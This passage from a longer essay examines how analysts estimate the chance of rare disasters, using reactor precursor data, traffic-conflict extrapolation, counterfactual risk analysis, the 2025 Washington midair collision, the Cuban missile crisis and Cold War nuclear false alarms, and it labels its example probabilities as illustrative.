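In the US, the 1970s rate of 23 in 10,000 almost certainly did not continue. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without core damage. At the old rate they would have had about ten accidents, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 30,000. But the chance of none is 64% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 96% at 1 in 100,000, so the record hardly distinguishes between those two rates. Precursors provide more evidence about recent plants than accidents do, but Sattison warns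 against reading trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its criteria for selecting events. This objection applies less to the fall between the first two rows, since analysts used the same criteria for both periods.

### Extending a curve to the point of contact

Road safety researchers can directly measure how close vehicles came to colliding, so they do not need an event tree. They film traffic at a junction for a few hours or days and calculate the time to collision for each pair of vehicles. They then fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero seconds, the point of contact. The curve comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record.

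One version keeps only the closest encounter in each block of time, such as an hour. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) argues that this can waste data, and instead uses every encounter closer than a chosen threshold. The standard curve for that method gives the probability that an encounter goes more than y seconds beyond the threshold:

P(more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

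Here σ sets how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, and ξ sets whether that decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the number of encounters falls by the same proportion with each equal step closer.

Suppose a camera records 200 encounters under 1.5 seconds in 100 hours, and the number halves with every tenth of a second closer to contact. Contact is 15 halvings away, so 100 hours should produce 200 ÷ 32,768, or about 0.006 crashes. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one crash every two years. The table compares this with two slightly different curves, using the same σ of 0.144 seconds.

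| Shape of the curve | Under 1.5 s | Under 1.4 s | Under 1.3 s | Under 1.0 s | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning speeds up (ξ = −0.1) | 200 | 98 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Steady halving (ξ = 0) | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Thinning slows down (ξ = 0.1) | 200 | 102 | 55 | 10 | 14 |

The three junctions look almost alike on film, but one never has a crash and another has more than one a month. With 200 encounters, the statistical error on ξ is about 0.07, so the researcher could not reliably tell the junction in the middle row from either of the others. Longer filming would reduce this error.

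In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko checked the method against real crashes. They used close encounters to predict right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights, without fitting the model to crash records, and reported a promising relationship between the predictions and past crashes. Their estimates were very uncertain because the observation period was short. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), which applies the method to simulated traffic, cites studies in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did.

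The curve also assumes that crashes are extreme versions of the encounters on film. But a driver who is asleep doesn't brake at all, so that crash isn't an extreme case of a careless driver braking late. Some crashes also start from positions that time to collision ignores. In the expressway data used in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, the car behind was no faster than the car in front in 51% of the observations, so the time to collision was infinite and those moments were left out of the curve.

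### Rerunning the past

Records of floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks are too short for fitting a curve. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2018), Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, proposes enlarging the record with downward counterfactuals. He starts from a real event and asks what small change would have turned it into a disaster, and how likely that change was. Each past event then yields a list of possible losses, each with a probability. In December 1994, for example, hijackers planned to crash an Air France jet into the Eiffel Tower, and French commandos stormed the plane because an informant had revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. His list therefore includes an attack on the tower, with a probability of perhaps a tenth, that is missing from a history of actual losses.

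The method works best when scientists understand what produces the variation. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) describes a study of the record rain that flooded southeast England in the winter of 2013–14. Researchers ran a climate model many times over the years 1981 to 2015, simulating many more winters than were actually observed. They found a 7% chance that at least one month in any given winter would beat the existing rainfall record. At that rate, the chance of a new record within ten winters is about 52%. Researchers can check such a model by comparing its ordinary winters with real ones.

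In May 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, to South Korea. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38 of them, and one patient infected about 80 others in a crowded hospital. In *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, Woo and Johnson imagine a worse version of this outbreak and argue that the world would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if people had considered it in 2015.

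A basic simulation of such an outbreak starts with one patient, randomly draws the number of people that patient infects, and does the same for each new patient until the outbreak ends. It repeats this thousands of times. The result depends mainly on the average number of people each patient infects. If that average is 0.8, every simulated outbreak eventually dies out, and the mean size is five cases. At 0.95, the mean size is 20 cases. A few outbreaks will be far larger, and their share of the total is an estimate of how likely chance alone is to produce outbreaks that large. A pandemic needs an average above 1, which would require a virus that spreads more easily or people who do less to stop it.

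Random draws cannot supply the probability that a virus would have been more contagious. One analyst might put it at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000. They could run identical simulations and still disagree a thousandfold about the chance of a pandemic. Imagined outcomes therefore need probabilities. Without them, the number of disasters in the record would depend on how many terrible versions of one outbreak an analyst imagined.

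In Woo's search procedure, people take turns making a past event a little worse, perhaps by 10%, until nobody can think of a plausible next step. This is a good way to find a neglected danger, but an outcome that takes four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. COVID-19 does not prove that the MERS exercise would have been a good forecast, because analysts can imagine many disasters and most will not happen. A fair test would need a list of imagined disasters, with probabilities, written in advance.

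### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a published route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. At the route's recommended maximum height of 200 ft, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 ft below a jet on the normal approach, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water.

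KBIA (2025) reported that NTSB investigators counted 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In the same period, they found 15,214 times when an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically, about 390 a month. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 ft apart horizontally and less than 200 ft apart vertically.

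The information was available before the crash. According to Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a statement to Congress by the board's chairwoman, an automatic system generated 874 reports of potentially risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who focused on whether anyone had broken the rules, classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers had unsuccessfully proposed moving or removing the route. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the available data in the probable cause of the accident.

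An analyst could have used the counts alone to estimate an upper limit on the chance of collision, though a very high one. If each of the 85 closest encounters had carried more than a 3.5% chance of collision, the chance of getting through all 85 without one would have been less than one in 20.

Extrapolating roughly from the recorded gaps to the point of contact gives a more useful answer. Two aircraft of these sizes touch if their centres pass within about 65 ft sideways and 20 ft vertically. If the 85 gaps had been spread evenly up to 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically, about 1 encounter in 230 would have been a collision. The airport had about 26 such encounters a year, which implies a collision roughly every nine years. The real spread was probably not even, because pilots and controllers act to keep aircraft apart. If their actions prevented nine collisions in ten, the interval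 would be about 90 years.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the worldwide rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours of jet flight. At that rate, the airport's roughly 290,000 commercial operations a year would lead to a collision about once in 13,000 years, if each involved ten minutes of flying nearby. Washington would have matched that average only if avoiding action had prevented all but about 1 in 1,500 of the collisions in the rough calculation. This comparison does not establish the true rate, and suitable assumptions are easier to choose after a crash than before one. But it would have been a strong reason to study the route, even for an analyst who was unsure of the rate by a factor of a hundred.

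The counts did not show which barriers remained in each encounter. An approach at 500 ft is much less dangerous when both crews can see each other than when neither can. On the night of the crash, the controller was relying on the helicopter crew to see the jet and avoid it. The crew said they had the jet in sight, but interference cut parts of two messages from the controller, including the instruction to pass behind it. The jet's collision warning system alerted its pilots to nearby traffic, but it was designed not to tell them to climb or descend so close to the ground. An event tree for some of the earlier encounters could have shown how often safety depended on a single crew looking at the right lights. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

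## How close did the Cuban missile crisis come to nuclear war?

Estimates of how close the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came to nuclear war rely on participants' memories and on historians' reconstructions from documents and interviews. Investigators counted thousands of recorded close encounters at Washington's airport, but no record that large exists for nuclear war.

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers debated in secret for six days, and at first most, including Kennedy, favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. On October 22 Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships hunted a Soviet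 submarine, B-59, that carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for what seemed to be a promise not to invade Cuba. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the historian Barton Bernstein writes that Kennedy also agreed to take American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, a part of the deal that stayed secret for about 25 years.

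### The odds the participants gave

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, published the best-known figure in a 1965 biography of the president. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter from about 2021 by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, presents it alongside the recollections of several advisers. The two comments from 2002 in the table appear in *Vasily Arkhipov* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Daniel Ellsberg gave his view in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*.

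| Person | Role in 1962 | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President | Odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even" (published 1965) |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | 1 in 100 (1988) |
| Douglas Dillon | Treasury Secretary | No "real risk of a nuclear exchange", as he and others saw it at the time |
| Robert McNamara | Defense Secretary | Thought during the crisis that he might not live out the week; in 2002 said it had been closer "than we knew at the time" |
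| Arthur Schlesinger | White House adviser and historian | "The most dangerous moment in human history" (2002) |
| Daniel Ellsberg | Pentagon consultant | Thought nuclear war very unlikely at the time; later judged the danger far greater |

Kennedy may have meant any war with the Soviet Union when he spoke of "war", while Bundy meant nuclear war. Both could then be right, but only if 2% to 3% of US-Soviet wars would have gone nuclear (0.01 ÷ 0.5 and 0.01 ÷ 0.33). That is hard to believe, given the nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had in Cuba and aboard their submarines. If one such war in five had gone nuclear, Kennedy's odds would imply a 7% to 10% chance of nuclear war.

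A Harvard Gazette article on Sorensen's recollections (2007) attributes odds of between one in three and even to historians judging in hindsight. Kennedy gave the same range, so this is probably his figure again and shouldn't count as a second estimate.

Kennedy didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons or that Khrushchev thought nuclear war suicidal. The first fact should have raised his estimate and the second lowered it. Dillon may have been thinking of American nuclear superiority. By Bernstein's figures, the United States could have fired about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250. That advantage might have deterred Khrushchev, but it would not have deterred an officer who believed the war had already started.

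### An American attack on Cuba

One path to nuclear war needed four steps: Kennedy attacks Cuba, Soviet troops there use short-range nuclear weapons against the invaders, the United States replies with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union does the same.

A US attack on Cuba was a real possibility. Kennedy's staff had prepared a version of his October 22 speech announcing that air strikes had already taken place, and on October 28 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, still recommended an air attack followed by an invasion. In December, The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that Kennedy had called the blockade only a first step, and that few of his advisers doubted the Soviets would react violently to anything stronger.

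Opinions differ most about the second step. McNamara later said that Soviet forces would "almost surely" have met an invasion with nuclear fire, and the Harvard Gazette reports that Soviet commanders in the field had the authority to use their nuclear weapons without asking the Kremlin. The historian Sergey Radchenko disputes that they had this authority in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas). He traces the claim to a draft order of September 8 that was never signed or sent, and the incomplete evidence suggests that on October 22 the Kremlin explicitly forbade any use of the nuclear weapons on the island. He concludes that the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, probably had no such authority.

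Orders not to use nuclear weapons without permission are a weaker safeguard than locks that prevent it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet weapons of the period had no devices to block unauthorised use. Special units normally kept the warheads for land-based weapons in separate storage, so a commander who wanted to disobey would have needed their help. But Radchenko notes that the Soviet military had no set procedures for an operation like the one in Cuba.

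Suppose, using invented numbers, that on October 27 the chance of an invasion was 20%. If Soviet officers had a 50% chance of using nuclear weapons against an invasion, the chance of nuclear use by this path was 10%. If the Kremlin's order against unauthorized use had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of nuclear use was 2%. Evidence about that order can therefore change the result fivefold, even if the estimate of what Kennedy would have done stays the same.

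### The two spy planes

Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any anti-aircraft site that destroyed a U-2. Four days later, a missile shot one down over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy decided not to attack after all, which infuriated the military. If he had kept to the plan, American bombs would probably have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev would have had to retaliate or accept a humiliation. Hellman suggests that Kennedy may have held back because he foresaw this.

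Soviet officers in Cuba fired the missile on their own initiative, which suggests that commanders there might also have gone beyond their instructions in a larger fight. The firing is weaker evidence that they would have used nuclear weapons on their own initiative, because Moscow had repeatedly forbidden their use.

About an hour earlier, Captain Charles Maultsby had lost his way over the Arctic and flown his U-2 deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots' discipline prevented their use. The two groups of fighters never met. A nuclear explosion would have required them to meet, an American pilot to fire, and the missile to work, so this path was probably less dangerous than an invasion.

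### What happened aboard B-59

On October 1 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) gives the warhead's yield as 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy didn't know about these weapons. It planned to drop small explosive charges as a signal for submarines to surface, and the State Department sent Moscow an explanation. The captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A lieutenant on one of the American destroyers recalled, in a press report reproduced by the Archive, that his crew also dropped hand grenades.

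The witnesses give different accounts of what B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, did on October 27.

| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | What Savitsky ordered | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, in an account published in 2002 | Aboard B-59, leading the radio intercept group | Before surfacing | An officer to ready the nuclear torpedo | He calmed down and consulted two officers |
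| Vasily Arkhipov, in 1997 | Aboard B-59, as the brigade's chief of staff | After surfacing | Nothing | Searchlights blinded him; then he saw that the American planes were firing past the boat |
| Ryurik Ketov, in 2012 | Commanding another of the submarines | After surfacing | An urgent dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo | A signalling officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called him back |
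| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, in later recollections | Aboard B-59, as a torpedo officer and the navigator | Before surfacing, and again after | The crew to ready the nuclear torpedo | He changed his mind |

In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov recalls that the air was foul, the temperature was 45°C or more, and men were fainting. After about four hours of explosions, the Americans dropped something stronger. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have started and that he would sink the Americans even if his own crew died. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a veto by Arkhipov.

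In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk he gave in Moscow, Arkhipov never mentioned a nuclear torpedo. He did say that Savitsky might have dived instinctively when the planes opened fire, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been aiming at it. "That is war," he said. The National Security Archive (2022) reads the talk as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the torpedo.

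Savitsky probably gave an angry order of some kind, since three men who were aboard say so. But they spoke decades later, and some may have known Orlov's story by then. None of them saw the exchange on the conning tower, and Drent warns that the submariners' recollections contain tall tales. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident, but this is weak evidence either way, because the commanders may have been protecting Savitsky or nothing worth reporting may have happened.

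The rules for firing are also in dispute. Drent thinks the most credible version is that only the defence minister could authorise nuclear use. The National Security Archive reports spoken instructions to fire if an attack breached the hull. Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive's specialist on the submarines, says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. According to an earlier Archive account, the officer guarding the torpedo on a sister boat, B-130, warned that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Podvig notes that naval crews had custody of their nuclear weapons at sea, so preventing an unauthorised launch from B-59 depended on the crew following the rules.

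### B-59 as a chain of steps

The reference moment is when the destroyers began dropping charges on B-59 on October 27. The values in this table are illustrative, and each is conditional on the steps above it. The last column shows the chance of nuclear war as that row's step moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their middle values.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Chance of nuclear war, low to high |
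|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savitsky orders the nuclear torpedo made ready | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 790 to 1 in 180 |
| Neither he nor his officers call it off | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 63 |
| The crew arms and fires it without Moscow's permission | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 in 950 to 1 in 120 |
| It destroys an American warship | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 in 440 to 1 in 250 |
| The American response leads to nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 in 950 to 1 in 120 |

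The chance of nuclear war is about 1 in 320 with every step at its middle value, 1 in 50,000 with all at their low values, and about 1 in 4 with all at their high values. The second step matters most because it can change the answer 25-fold by itself. Its low value fits Orlov's version, in which an experienced captain lost his temper and then regained it. Its high value fits a version in which only Arkhipov prevented a launch. The outcome would then have depended on which boat he happened to sail in, since the brigade had spread its staff officers among the four submarines.

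Hellman's estimate for B-59, around 25%, covers only the first three steps, up to the firing of the torpedo. The table's values put that chance between 1 in 2,500 and about 1 in 3. Hellman bases his estimate on reports that one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. This is very little evidence, and, as he says, it depends on the reports being accurate. The other submarines add only a little evidence. American forces made three of the four surface, and none fired. If each had faced the same chance of firing, three safe outcomes would rule out only chances above about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

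The steps also share causes. Heat, bad air and the lack of news from Moscow affected the whole crew, so if Savitsky's officers had failed to restrain him, the torpedo crew would also have been more likely to obey him. The third step may therefore need a higher probability than it would with a rested crew.

Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The testimony gives good reason to think Arkhipov helped calm his captain. But this saved the world only if the torpedo crew would otherwise have obeyed an order to fire and the American response would have led to nuclear war.

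### What the archives changed

For about 25 years the public story came largely from Kennedy's circle. Sorensen, Schlesinger and the president's brother Robert described a leader who had managed the crisis with great skill, and they concealed the Jupiter deal. In the late 1980s Soviet officials began to share their side with American scholars such as Raymond Garthoff (*Cuban Missile Crisis*). The US government gradually released the recordings of Kennedy's meetings. Historians learned of the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1992, and a conference in Havana made B-59 famous in 2002. By 2023, when Morgan surveyed the literature in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the accepted story was of a dangerous draw that owed something to luck.

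Much of the new evidence was a reason to raise the estimates. Bundy published his estimate of 1 in 100 in 1988, so it left out B-59 and the short-range weapons in Cuba, which he didn't know about. Anyone who accepted his figure for the other dangers should put the total risk higher.

Other discoveries were reasons to lower them. The Jupiter deal showed that Kennedy would make concessions to avoid a war. Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, hinted at a nuclear strike on the United States, and Radchenko finds no sign in the surviving notes of Kremlin meetings that the Soviet leaders intended one. In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified more files, including a report to Khrushchev on the U-2 shootdown. *Blundering on the Brink*, the Wilson Center's introduction to them, describes an operation so badly planned that tropical heat and damp ruined equipment.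 Such incompetence makes accidents more likely, even when leaders want peace.

Specialists still disagree on a figure. In a 2008 paper, Hellman put the probability that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon between 1% and 50%. He now argues that at least one of 15 crises like that of 1962 would probably end in nuclear war. For that to be more likely than not, each would need a chance of at least 4.5%. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to score how close any of them came because experts disagree.

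### Judging from October 22 or from October 27

On October 22 nobody knew whether Soviet ships would try to run the blockade, or what accidents the following days would bring. By October 27 the ships had stopped, which removed one danger. But the U-2 pilot Rudolf Anderson had been shot down and killed over Cuba, American forces were preparing to invade, Castro was urging Khrushchev to strike first, and American destroyers had surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviets withdrew theirs from Cuba, and the danger began to fall.

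The chance of nuclear war as of October 22 is an average over the ways the week could have gone. Suppose half of those ways led to a day as dangerous as October 27, with a 10% chance of nuclear war from that point, and the other half led to an easier settlement with a 2% chance. The chance on October 22 was then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. If the Jupiter offer cut the remaining danger to 3%, the chance was 6% on October 22, 10% on October 27 before the offer, and 3% after it. Starting from October 16 would probably give a figure above 6%, because Kennedy had not yet chosen the blockade over air strikes.

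### Did luck decide the outcome?

The historian Martin Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012) begins with an imagined history in which the crisis became a war that killed 200 million North Americans. In an essay published by George Mason University, he argues that world war was closer than Kennedy or Khrushchev realised, and that the danger came from Savitsky, a Soviet submarine captain, because neither leader would have started a war. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argues that officials and scholars too readily treat a good ending as proof of good control, when some dangers passed for reasons outside anyone's control.

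The testimony about B-59 fits this argument well, because it describes obstacles that nobody had designed as barriers. Arkhipov said a searchlight kept Savitsky from ordering a dive, and Ketov said a signalling officer was in Savitsky's way on the stairs.

Bernstein lists four dangerous errors: an American alert order sent over open channels, a test launch of a long-range missile from California, B-59, and Maultsby's flight. If each independently had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 4%. At 10% each, it was about 34%. For nuclear war to have been more likely than not, each would have needed a chance of about 16%.

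Even 10% looks too high for two of the four. A test launch or an open alert could start a war only if Soviet leaders mistook it for an attack and fired first. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles could not stay at high readiness, that their warheads were normally in storage, and that it began its major programme of warning radars only in the late 1960s. A false alarm in 1962 would therefore have been unlikely to lead to a quick launch.

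### Would the leaders have backed down?

Radchenko stresses that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both lived through war and wanted to avoid a nuclear one. Their conduct on October 27 and 28 supports him. Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death and gave up the Jupiters, and Khrushchev accepted a public defeat. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, revealed in 1987 that the president had prepared a further concession, in which the United Nations would publicly propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. So Kennedy probably would not have invaded within a day or two if Khrushchev had refused the first offer.

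Radchenko agrees that the chance of nuclear war arising from B-59 was "exceedingly small", although he also says that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. The leaders' caution could not have stopped Savitsky from firing, but it could have affected what happened next. In the illustrative chain, lowering the probability of the last step from 0.8 to 0.1 makes the overall probability eight times smaller.

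There are reasons not to lower the estimate that far. Both leaders took large risks before they retreated. On October 18 Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy to try private diplomacy first, but Kennedy chose a public confrontation. In September Kennedy had warned against Soviet missiles in Cuba, and on October 16 he admitted that he should have said he didn't care. Each leader learned how far the other would go to avoid war only as the crisis ended, or later. A president who had just lost a warship to a nuclear torpedo would have faced far stronger demands for retaliation than Kennedy did over the loss of one pilot, and he could not have quickly known that the submarine's captain had acted alone.

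## Why do historians disagree about the nuclear false alarms and the 1983 war scare?

Most nuclear close calls of the Cold War, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, began with something small, such as a disintegrating airplane, a faulty chip or a military exercise. Writers who disagree about these events often agree on most of what happened but differ over what could have happened next.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

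Shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the two hydrogen bombs aboard fell to the ground. Each had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute, and its mechanisms went through most of the steps that would have followed a deliberate drop.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that became public in 2013. He found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed to protect it, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Air Force had said in 1961 that there was no danger of one. It was relying on the switch, since a bomb with the switch set to "safe" was not supposed to explode. Jones thought a short circuit in a disintegrating airplane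 could have armed the bomb anyway. Estimating the risk therefore requires the switch's failure rate during a mid-air break-up, which nobody has measured and which is probably much higher than its failure rate in ordinary service.

The wider accident record provides a little more evidence. A Pentagon list of serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries, and none ended in a nuclear explosion. That makes an average chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident unlikely, at the 95% confidence level, but 1% or 5% would fit the record. Some of the early bombs lacked their nuclear capsules, so they provide no evidence about complete weapons like those at Goldsboro.

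### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Interceptor fighters took off while officers checked the warning. According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British think tank Chatham House, NORAD could confirm the alarm was false only because it had access to the Air Force's radars.

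At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, General William Odom reportedly called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom corrected the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling Carter when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected anything. A failed computer chip was putting 2s where zeros belonged.

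An independent set of sensors stopped both alarms, because the faults were in the computers that passed on and displayed warnings and could not make a radar detect missiles. Carter was another barrier. He could have chosen to wait, because American missile submarines would have survived a first strike.

False alarms were also common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate, counted 147 in the 18 months to June 1980 that officers had to assess as possible attacks, or about 98 a year. An officer who expected a real attack once in 50 years should have thought that only about 1 alarm in 4,900 was real. If the same officer saw a 10% chance of an attack during one week of a crisis, and false alarms continued at their normal rate of about two a week, each alarm would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being real. The same fault is therefore much more dangerous in a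 crisis, and officers' composure in June 1980 is weak evidence of how they would have reacted in October 1962.

### From Petrov's screen to a launch

The best-known false alarm came at a tense time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on September 1, 1983, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Western Europe. As Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on September 26 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

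Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because five missiles were far too few for an American first strike and the system could not see their exhaust trails. He also knew the system's weaknesses. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He thought sunlight reflected from American territory might have fooled the satellite.

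Stanislav Petrov, whom popular accounts call the man who saved the world, did so only if every later barrier to a launch would have failed. The table lists the steps from the alarm on his screen to a launch, with invented probabilities.

| Step towards a launch | What is known of Soviet procedure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov reports a real attack | Protocol required him to pass on a warning at once | 0.5 |
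| His superiors still believe it after checking | Ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and they showed nothing unusual | 0.02 |
| The leaders order a launch before any warhead lands | Disputed | 0.1 |

Multiplying the three gives 1 in 1,000. If Petrov had reported an attack, the chance would have been 1 in 500, so in this example his decision halved the danger. Lewis and colleagues accept that a superior might have reached the same conclusion.

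The last step is the hardest to judge. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, although it also invested in the ability to launch sooner. If its leaders would almost certainly have waited for explosions, the last probability might be 0.005 and the overall chance 1 in 20,000. But in 2025 the National Security Archive published a CIA study that it interprets as showing that Soviet doctrine did include launching on warning. If that was a firm policy, the last probability might be 0.5 and the overall chance 1 in 200.

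The policy also affects how much the radars helped. According to Lewis and colleagues, the leaders would have had 8 to 10 minutes to retaliate, but it took 15 to 20 minutes to become clear that Petrov was right. The radars were therefore a strong barrier only if the leaders were willing to wait for them.

### Able Archer: two sets of documents

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, through a project called RYaN. During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians disagree about whether anyone in Moscow feared that Able Archer was cover for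 a real attack.

US intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had seen no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The following year Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain, escaped to the West. He described a KGB telegram from November 8 or 9 that suggested to him that Moscow feared the countdown to an American first strike had begun. In January 1989 Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, wrote a memo complaining that the government had never properly examined the episode.

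The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, then studied hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In February 1990 it reported that some Soviet forces seemed to have been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive got the report released in 2015 after trying for 12 years.

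Nate Jones, who worked at the National Security Archive, published a collection of documents in 2016 and argued that the Soviet Union feared an actual attack. In 2013, the Archive had shown that the 1983 Able Archer exercise had at least four new features, which is evidence against the claim that it was too routine to alarm anyone. A British intelligence report from March 1984 describes some of the changes, including new message formats and messages that moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert.

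The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, objects that nearly all this evidence comes from the West. American beliefs about Soviet fears are poor evidence of what the Soviets feared. He used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents, along with interviews with Soviet officials, and they suggest that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was calm:

- East German officers knew the script beforehand and noted that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation.
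- Soviet officers listened to the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order.
- RYaN was still a research project, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business.
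- The alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons.

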